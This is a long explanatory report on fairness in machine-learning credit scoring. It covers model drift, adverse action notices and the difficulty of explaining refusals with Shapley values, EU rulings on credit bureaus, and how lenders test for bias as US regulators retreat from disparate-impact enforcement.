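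Recalibrating an outdated model, the usual repair, can also create unfairness. Suppose the model gives 10,000 borrowers a 6% risk of default, 8,000 of them in group A and 2,000 in group B, and at launch 6% of each group default. A recession then hits the industries where most members of A work. Their default rate rises to 12%, while B's stays at 6%. The lender observes an overall rate of 10.8% and recalibrates the model, which now gives similar applicants an estimate of 10.8%. This is right on average but above the lender's cutoff, so the lender refuses them all, including people in B whose risk never changed. Recalibrating each group separately would solve the problem but violate ECOA. The lender could add a variable for the applicant's industry instead.

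*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* measured how fairness gaps changed over several test years. The racial gap in approvals varied between about 1 and 3 percentage points, and a gap in error rates between 1 and 8. Both gaps changed most in 2020–2021, when the data included a simulated recession. A recalibration method that took account of groups cut the approval gap by 2.6 points on average without changing AUC. The result is encouraging, but it depends partly on how realistic the simulated recession is, and a US lender could not use the method if it required applicants' race at the time of scoring.

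Wicker's certificates address part of this danger. They guarantee that a network treats similar people similarly, both for the population in the data and for any other population within a chosen distance of it, so a lender's certificate could still hold when its mix of applicants changes moderately. But the guarantee doesn't depend on who repays, so it would have held throughout the recession in the example, while the model refused good borrowers in B.

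A more direct check is to reduce a model's gap between groups using one year's data and then measure the gap in later years, as *Retiring Adult* (2021) did with income predictions based on US census surveys. Lenders that already test accuracy on later borrowers can use the same loans to check whether the gap has stayed smaller.

### When robustness costs one group more

The clearest evidence that robustness can conflict with fairness comes from image recognition. Adversarial training makes a model more resistant to attacks by training it on inputs altered to fool it. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that this raised the error rate much more for cats and dogs, which were already the hardest to recognize, than for cars and ships. The hard categories also gained less protection from attacks. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found similar disparities across datasets and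 types of model. Giving the weaker categories more weight in training reduced the disparities but lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

Neither paper tested borrowers, and a lender's model does not predict whether a borrower belongs to group B. The findings could still be relevant to lending because credit scores are already less accurate for minority applicants, partly because more of them have thin credit files. If robust training mainly harms the cases that are hardest to predict, these applicants are the most at risk.

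A simple safeguard against bad data can have the same effect. Suppose a lender refuses the 100 applicants with thin files because it can't tell the 80 with a 5% risk from the 20 with a 35% risk. If a new rent record lets the model identify the 80, the lender can approve them. But if the lender worries about mistakes in rent records and requires that no single entry can change a decision, all 100 return to the average estimate of 11% and the lender refuses them again. Someone with 15 accounts loses little under the same rule, because the other 14 contain much of the same information.

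If group B has more thin files, the safeguard widens the gap between the groups. The lender could instead confirm the rent record with the landlord whenever the decision depends on it. This costs more per application, but it protects against the error and keeps the only evidence that these applicants repay.

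## What must a refused applicant be told, and how stable are the reasons?

The invented lender refuses the applicant whose file shows someone else's missed payment. She can have the record corrected only if she learns that missed payments counted against her. US law therefore entitles her to an adverse action notice giving the main reasons for the refusal. A lender that uses a machine-learning model must first work out those reasons, and the result depends on choices that the law mostly leaves to the lender.

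### Who gets a notice, and when

A lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a refusal must be in writing. The lender must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them, and it must answer such a request within 30 days. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all of this orally. When a couple applies together, the lender has to notify only one of them, the "primary applicant" if it is clear who that is.

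Existing customers have the same right if the lender closes their account, refuses to raise their credit limit or worsens their terms, unless it changes the terms for a whole class of accounts.

The notice requirement has a large gap. Under ECOA, a lender takes no adverse action when an applicant asks for one loan but accepts its offer of a smaller or more expensive one. The women with short credit histories whom the invented lender overcharges all get loans, so it never has to give them reasons.

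### How specific the reasons must be

The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal, so "You did not reach our minimum score" is not enough. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if it looks odd to the applicant; the commentary's example is "age of automobile". The commentary doesn't require a particular number of reasons, but it states that more than four are unlikely to help.

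The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

If a knockout rule caused the refusal, the notice must name the factor in that rule. If the applicant passes the model but a loan officer refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose the key factors that lowered a credit score they used, but sending that list does not satisfy ECOA.

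### A guard against discrimination

Congress added the notice requirement in 1976, and the Senate committee called the notices "a strong and necessary adjunct to the antidiscrimination purpose of the legislation". The theory was that a lender who has to explain a refusal is less likely to refuse for a reason it can't admit. The committee also wanted applicants to learn how to improve their credit and to catch mistakes.

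The deterrent works only if lenders tell the truth. The CFPB found that Citibank had given false reasons to applicants it refused because of their Armenian-sounding surnames. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the deterrent is also aimed mainly at disparate treatment. The invented lender's old rule against short credit histories fell more heavily on group B, but each refused applicant would have received an accurate notice citing "limited credit experience" and would not have learned about the disparity.

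### The two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, and that failing to understand the model is no defense. A footnote warns that explanation software only approximates a model, so the lender must be able to validate the approximation. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) adds that lenders can't rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms when the listed reasons are not the real ones.

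On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other documents. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the agency gave general reasons. It wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, and it was cutting back its own enforcement. The agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

Lenders' legal duties have hardly changed. ECOA has no exemption for complex models, and the 2026 rule that removed the effects test left the notice requirement alone. The commentary in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* already contained the main point of the 2023 circular. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references" rather than tick the closest listed reason, "insufficient credit references".

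The withdrawal removed the explicit warning about validating explanation software and made action by the CFPB less likely, but applicants and states can still sue. Two months later, Massachusetts settled with Earnest over allegations that included inaccurate reasons for refusals. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that lenders in Colorado will also have to show refused customers the data their AI used.

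### Turning a score into reasons

A lender's software usually picks the reasons from a list of standard phrases called reason codes. It chooses them by comparing the applicant with a reference applicant or group that scored higher and dividing the difference in score among the variables.

For a formula that adds up weighted variables, each variable's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference's. With the mistaken second missed payment included, the applicant has a debt share of 35%, two missed payments and ten years of credit history, so her z is −1.8. The table compares her with three references. The first two, each with a z of −2.2, would only just have been approved. The third is a very safe borrower.

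| Reference | Share from debts | Share from missed payments | Share from credit history | Total gap in z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all barely approved applicants: 30% debt share, 1 missed payment, 4 years | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average of barely approved applicants with two missed payments: 15%, 2 missed, 10 years | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Strong applicant: 20%, none missed, 20 years | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

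Her file and the formula are the same in every row. Compared with barely approved applicants as a whole, she is refused mainly for missed payments, and her ten years of history count in her favor. Compared with the strong applicant, the same ten years are the second-biggest reason for refusing her. Compared with people who had also missed two payments, her debts are the only reason. A notice based on that last comparison would give her no reason to check her payment record, which contains the mistake.

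The commentary to Regulation B lets a lender compare a refused applicant with applicants at or slightly above the passing score or with all applicants, or use any other method that gives substantially similar results. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line, because the notice should explain why the lender refused someone instead of approving her. That is a good reason to reject the strong applicant as a reference, but it does not show which of the other two to use, since people reach the approval line with very different files.

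Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the choice of comparison group matters. They simulated credit-bureau files, trained a model made of many decision trees and took 400 refused applicants from each of five simulated samples. They compared each applicant first with 50 barely approved people, then with the 50 barely approved people whose files the model treated as most similar to the applicant's. The leading reason for refusal differed between the two comparisons for 32% of applicants. In one extreme case, the applicant had one account more than 90 days past due and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. In the first comparison, late payments accounted for more than the entire gap between him and the approved people, and card debt slightly helped him. In the second, card debt became the main reason.

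The 32% comes from simulated borrowers, so the figure at a real lender could be quite different. Comparing an applicant with similar files makes the notice more relevant to what she could have done better given her past, but it clearly hides whatever she has in common with them, including errors. A lender that does this also risks departing from the methods the commentary accepts.

### Shapley values when variables interact

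In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor often depends on another, so the lender can't simply multiply weights by differences. Shapley values, which come from game theory, account for this. The software starts with the reference's file, changes one factor at a time to the applicant's value and records how much the score moves. It repeats this for every order of changes, and each factor's share is its average effect. The shares add up to the difference between the two scores. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at Wells Fargo, proposed this procedure for adverse action notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it.

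Shanklin and colleagues give an example of what the averaging can hide. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit cards together raise an applicant's log-odds of default (the z in the invented formula) by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. Of credit history and card use, whichever the software changes first adds 0 and the other adds 4, so each gets an average of 2. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore name late payments and inquiries and omit the combination, which has the largest effect.

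But fixing the card use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than fixing either problem listed in the notice. If the card balance were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

An alternative is to rank factors by how much the score improves when the lender changes only that one. But if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes none of the penalty to either factor. Shapley values would split it between them. Regulation B doesn't mention interactions, so a lender can defend either ranking as long as it can explain why the factors it names are the principal ones.

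### Do the explanation tools work?

FinRegLab's 2023 project with Stanford economists also tested whether explanation tools identify the variables that drive a credit model's predictions. Only some did so reliably, so a lender can't assume that the tool it buys will give accurate reasons.

Part of the difficulty is that "accurate" has several definitions, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that common ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the notice to the same applicant gives only one reason. One test sets the named factor to the reference's value and measures how far the estimated risk falls. Changing the short credit history this way lowers the log-odds by 4 and changing the late payments lowers them by 3, so credit history is the better explanation. Another test keeps the named factor and sets everything else to the reference's values. Late payments alone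 add 3 to the log-odds and a short history alone adds nothing, so late payments are the better explanation under this test. A vendor's claim that its reasons are accurate therefore means little unless the vendor specifies the test.

### Another model, another reason

Model multiplicity affects reasons as well as decisions. Suppose the invented lender has a second formula that predicts default about equally well:

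z = −4.7 + 8 × (debt share) + 0.3 × (missed payments) − 0.05 × (years of credit history)

The new model gives the refused applicant the same 14.2% risk as the old one, and the average barely approved applicant the same 10%. But debts now account for 0.40 of the gap between them and missed payments for 0.30, instead of 0.10 and 0.60. Both notices would be accurate, because the law requires the reasons to reflect what the lender's model scored, not what causes default. With three variables, both notices would probably list both reasons, but with 200 variables and room for four reasons, a change like this can remove a reason from the list.

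Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation gives a rough idea of how often the top reason changes. They generated the data, so they could compare their model with each borrower's true risk. The model performed nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.863 to 0.869 against 0.865 to 0.870 for the true risk. The two agreed on the leading reason for 93.2% of refused applicants when explained against the same reference applicants. No lender has the true risk function, and two imperfect models could disagree more often. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, which studied a credit-card default model, found that the consistency of Shapley explanations depended on the variable's importance.

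Changes in the stated reasons matter most to applicants who follow the advice in a notice. An applicant may spend a year paying down her debts, apply again, and find that the lender has refitted its model and now cites her missed payments.

### The EU: SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Someone subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear whether these rules covered credit bureaus, which calculate scores but leave the lending decision to others.

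In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman credit, and she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It told her the score and the general method but kept the weights secret. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and the bureau could say it had decided nothing.

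A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. A complicated formula is not enough, because few people could understand it, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims a trade secret can't simply refuse to explain. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

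An EU lender that decides automatically therefore has to explain more than an American one, which can just list "delinquent credit obligations". The invented lender could tell the applicant that with one missed payment instead of two, her estimated risk would have been 8.3% and it would have approved her. It could equally tell her that it would have approved her with debt payments at 15% of her income, or with 18 years of credit history. All three statements are true, but only the first would lead her to the error. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) treats such statements and the American lists as two versions of the same thing, since both highlight a few variables, which somebody has to choose, and leave out the rest.

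When a lender assesses an applicant automatically, the Consumer Credit Directive lets her ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view and have the lender review the decision, with a person involved.

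## Does legal pressure make lenders test their models?

A refused applicant can learn from her notice which factors counted against her, but not whether the model refuses group B more often than group A. The lender has to check that itself. People who test lenders' models have told researchers that lenders check mainly because federal examiners expect it, and much less because a borrower might sue. Since the summer of 2025, most federal examiners have stopped looking for disparate impact, and there is little direct evidence of how lenders have responded.

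### Thirty-five interviews

*The Fair Lending Model* gives the best account of what lenders do in private. Emily Black, Miranda Bogen, Logan Koepke and three colleagues interviewed 11 engineers, 10 people at vendors and other outside firms, seven lawyers and seven regulators. The researchers approached more than 100 people, partly through their own contacts, and promised not to identify participants or their employers. They asked engineers about methods and measures, and lawyers about how disparate-impact law affected testing.

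The interviews are good evidence that a practice exists, but not of how common it is. The interviewees came from dozens of organizations but are not a representative sample. None came from a small lender or a state regulator, and people who agree to discuss fair lending may care about it more than those who decline. Some interviewees may have made their employers sound better than they are. The researchers also have views on the subject. Black had already argued for a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models, and Bogen and Koepke work for nonprofits that advocate on technology and civil rights.

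### How the lenders tested

Everyone who worked at a lender covered by the fair-lending laws described a dedicated fair-lending team. These teams usually began by rating each model's risk, based mostly on how directly the model affects customers. Models that approve or price loans got a full disparate-impact review, and other models got a less extensive one. Many lenders also sorted variables into red, yellow and green lists. Red variables were banned, yellow ones needed more analysis, and green ones had a clear connection to credit.

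Beyond that, practice varied widely. One lender compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate and rated the model low-risk if it did not widen the difference between groups. This is close to a calibration test, which an accurate model can pass even when approval rates differ greatly between groups. Another lender often skipped statistical testing for models built on ordinary credit data. Its lawyer said that the law was unclear and that the lender wasn't sure what it would change if it found a disparity.

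When lenders did look for a less discriminatory model, most only tried removing one variable at a time. A former regulator said companies rarely went further, though several engineers thought this method no longer worked for machine learning. A few lenders trained thousands of candidate models and, from those that performed within 1–2% of the best, chose the one with the smallest disparity.

Many lenders also kept race and sex data away from their modelers, so that nobody could accuse them of building race into a model. A separate compliance team ran the tests. At some lenders it could not share the results, so the modelers learned only that they had to change something. One engineer described going back and forth with the compliance team, trying to fix a model without seeing the analysis. Another quit partly because of this arrangement.

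One lender let its modelers use a tool that measured bias without showing them anyone's race. The lender limited how often they could run the tool, because a modeler who tried 150 versions of a model could work out from the changing results which variables were associated with race.

### Who decides, and how much accuracy to give up

The fair-lending team usually only advised, and executives could reject a less discriminatory model as too expensive and accept the legal risk of keeping the old one. Interviewees described long arguments about how much performance a lender should sacrifice. According to a lawyer at an outside firm, some modelers whose model had a KS of 0.50 would reject an alternative at 0.49.

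The same lawyer complained that lenders let a model lose 2.5% or 5% of its performance through drift before they retrain it, but won't accept a similar loss to narrow a disparity. The complaint is mostly fair, but the two losses aren't exactly the same, because the fairer model will drift too. If it starts at a KS of 0.48 and the original at 0.50, a 5% loss from drift lowers them to 0.456 and 0.475. Lenders also tolerate drift partly because rebuilding a model is slow and expensive. These are reasons to weigh the drawbacks of switching, but they don't justify refusing to accept any loss.

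### Examinations and lawsuits

Examiners visit lenders whether or not anyone has complained. They can see every applicant's file and tell a lender to fix a problem before it leads to a penalty. A lawyer at one lender said it worried more about regulators than about lawsuits "because we go through fair lending exams all the time". The lender searched for alternatives and documented the search mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. Settlements also helped, because fair-lending staff cited them when asking their employers to do more.

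Examiners' expectations also limited the testing. An engineer said that firms tested mostly for race and sex, and had little interest in other protected characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

Several interviewees thought the testing would not happen at all without regulation. Compliance staff have some motive to believe this, since fear of regulators is their best argument inside the company, and the researchers' direct comparison of examinations with lawsuits relies on quotations from one lawyer. But the claim fits lenders' incentives, because private suits over a model are hard to bring and, with ECOA's cap on punitive damages, often not worth much.

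Other fields have discrimination laws but no routine examinations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, relies almost entirely on workers' complaints to enforce Title VII. New York City's 2021 law requiring bias audits of hiring software has had little effect, and studies that Black and colleagues cite have looked for weaknesses that might explain why. Earlier research found that companies not covered by fair-lending laws don't always have teams that test for bias.

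These comparisons support the interviewees' view, but they can't isolate the effect of examinations. Lenders also have repayment records, which make models easier to evaluate than hiring decisions, and they employ many statisticians for other reasons. Insurers are a better comparison because they have similar data and staff. An interviewee who knew the insurance industry had not seen regular bias testing there and thought insurers would test only if required to. This is one person's impression, though, and no federal law like ECOA covers insurance in general.

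### What federal examiners still look for

The federal retreat is a more direct test, because the same lenders now face different examinations. Ncontracts (2026), a compliance-software company, reports that every federal bank regulator except the Federal Reserve changed its approach to fair-lending examinations in 2026.

| Agency | What changed | What continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OCC (national banks) | No disparate-impact reviews; no fixed schedule of fair-lending risk assessments for community banks | Risk-based reviews; screening of mortgage data for signs of intentional discrimination |
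| FDIC (many state-chartered banks) | No disparate-impact reviews; timing depends on size and rating | Checks for disparate treatment |
| National Credit Union Administration | Moved away from disparate impact | Reviews of credit unions' compliance systems |
| CFPB (large banks and some nonbanks) | Far fewer examinations; no disparate impact under ECOA | Reviews of fair-lending risk, including in models |
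| Federal Reserve (other state-chartered banks) | No announced cutback | Reviews of redlining, pricing disparities and compliance systems |

Some banks will rarely be examined for fair lending. A well-rated bank with less than $350 million in assets can now expect an FDIC compliance examination about once every six years. The OCC also postponed its fair-lending examinations until the end of January 2026, according to Colorado Banker, a trade magazine.

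Examiners still consider lenders' models. The CFPB updated its examination procedures in August 2026 to remove disparate impact under ECOA, but it kept a section on the risks of models, according to the law-firm blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026). An examiner could still ask whether a lender chose a variable as a stand-in for race. Cooley's *Key Fair Lending Updates From the Fed's 2025 Interagency Webinar* reports that Federal Reserve examiners were still looking at pricing disparities in December 2025.

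### Has testing declined?

The two testing firms that are suing the CFPB provide the most direct evidence of a decline. In their May 2026 complaint, filed jointly with the National Fair Housing Alliance, both say that clients have reduced their spending because of the rule. SolasAI adds that other companies paused negotiations over new contracts and that it had to delay raising capital for its disparate-impact product.

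These are specific claims about events, so they are better evidence than a forecast. But the firms give no figures, and they have to show that the rule harmed them to be able to sue. They also filed the complaint almost two months before the rule took effect. A client that spends less on an outside firm may have stopped testing or may have started doing it in-house.

Some lenders have responded to regulators' signals about special purpose credit programs. Place (2026) reports in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* that some banks dismantled these programs before federal regulators issued guidance against them in August. But the programs openly used race, and banks expected regulators to forbid them. Testing a model remains legal, so lenders have less reason to stop testing.

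Two surveys give a more mixed picture, but both predate the rule and neither measured model testing:

- Wolters Kluwer (2025), which sells compliance software, found that its index of US lenders' concern about regulation and risk had dropped from 99 to 88 in a year. Even so, 64% of respondents rated fair lending a high or moderate concern.
- Devlin and Knox (2026), in *The 2026 ProSight Compliance Outlook Survey*, report on 150 compliance leaders at US and Canadian institutions. In early 2026, 93% expected their institution to focus on material financial risks and move away from "box-checking". Yet 76% expected the federal approach to raise their compliance budgets, and 44% thought fair lending and consumer protection would need more resources over the next three years.

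One reason for this apparent contradiction is that many lenders don't expect the retreat to last. In the second survey, 55% described it as a short-term shift that could change under a new administration, and the chief risk officer of a New England bank company expected a future administration to judge what banks do now. ECOA's five-year limit on bringing lawsuits supports this caution.

State enforcement is another reason. A respondent from California assumed that the state would offset any federal relief. California's legislature has since passed a bill to step up enforcement of lending-discrimination law, according to *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, September 2026). It is still unknown whether state examiners will look for disparities in models as federal examiners did.

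Lenders may also find fair-lending analysis useful for their business. The ABA Banking Journal (2026), the magazine of the American Bankers Association, advises banks to reuse their fair-lending analyses to find new customers. But this advice is mainly about mapping markets and comparing a bank with its competitors, and has little to do with credit-risk models.

But a lender may now see testing itself as a risk. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal duty could expose a company to more liability, because a test that finds a disparity leaves a record. Two business groups, the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce, warned in their comments on the proposed rule that lenders might stop looking for disparities and correcting them if the CFPB could treat the correction as disparate treatment.

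A bank that makes both mortgages and car loans may find it simplest to keep one testing program for both, because the FHA still applies to the mortgages. A company that makes only car loans or issues only credit cards has the least reason to keep testing. If testing is declining, it will probably decline first at those companies. There seems to be no public survey of whether lenders have kept testing since July.

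### Paperwork

Critics say this kind of legal pressure produces documents rather than fairer lending. The interviews offer considerable support for this view. An engineer who had also worked as a regulator said that many lenders wanted "a credible performance" of a search that would satisfy their examiners. When a model had a disparity, the lender often prepared a memo listing the model's variables, performance, test results and any alternatives, with reasons for rejecting them. Some lenders justified a disparity by citing lost profits or industry practice without looking for another model.

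Some lenders in the same interviews had searched thoroughly, so the pressure produced more than paperwork. But the researchers did not measure how often a search led a lender to adopt a different model, or how many more people got loans as a result. Some interviewees blamed vague expectations and wanted regulators to set a numerical limit on acceptable performance loss. A clear limit would make a sham search harder to defend, but it might also discourage lenders from trying newer methods.

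### Costs

The ICBA, a trade group for community banks, argued in its *Letter to the CFPB on Its Reg B Proposal* (2025) that removing disparate impact would reduce uncertainty and protect small banks from costly litigation. The American Bankers Association also supported the change, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA supports proposed changes to fair lending enforcement* (2025). The CFPB suggested that lenders' savings "could be passed on to consumers through lower prices" and predicted faster applications and more variety, but it had no data to estimate the savings.

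The argument is plausible for small lenders because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose a full testing program costs $500,000 a year. That is about $89 per loan, or nearly 0.9 percentage points of interest, for the invented lender with 5,640 loans of $10,000, and 50 cents per loan for a lender with a million loans. But small lenders often use simpler models that are cheaper to test, and $500,000 may be far too high for them. Settlements over credit-risk models have also cost little so far.

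The CFPB also argued that fear of disparate-impact claims may stop lenders from adopting policies that would widen access to credit. The plaintiffs reply that the CFPB gave no examples. They cite a comment from the Innovation Council that disparate-impact law supports innovation. The council's members include the lending platform Upstart and the payments company Block. These companies may benefit from a legal standard that rewards new ways of assessing borrowers, so their view may not hold for ordinary banks.

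### Quotas

The CFPB's most serious objection to disparate-impact liability is that it encourages lenders to balance their outcomes by race. The plaintiffs say the agency gave no example of this from the five decades in which Regulation B included the effects test. Most of the evidence from the interviews is against the claim. They describe lenders that hide race data from their modelers and avoid methods that use race in training, which is not how lenders would behave if they were trying to balance outcomes.

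There is weak evidence of a milder distortion, in which banks adjust their approvals to look better on the regulators' measure. Greenwald and colleagues' results on BISG fit this theory.

The plaintiffs overstate the opposite case when they claim that removing unjustified barriers helps all borrowers without disadvantaging anyone. That is true of some changes, such as adjusting for untaxed income, but not of every switch between models. The hypothetical lender's alternative model would approve 80 fewer people in group A, some of whom would have repaid.
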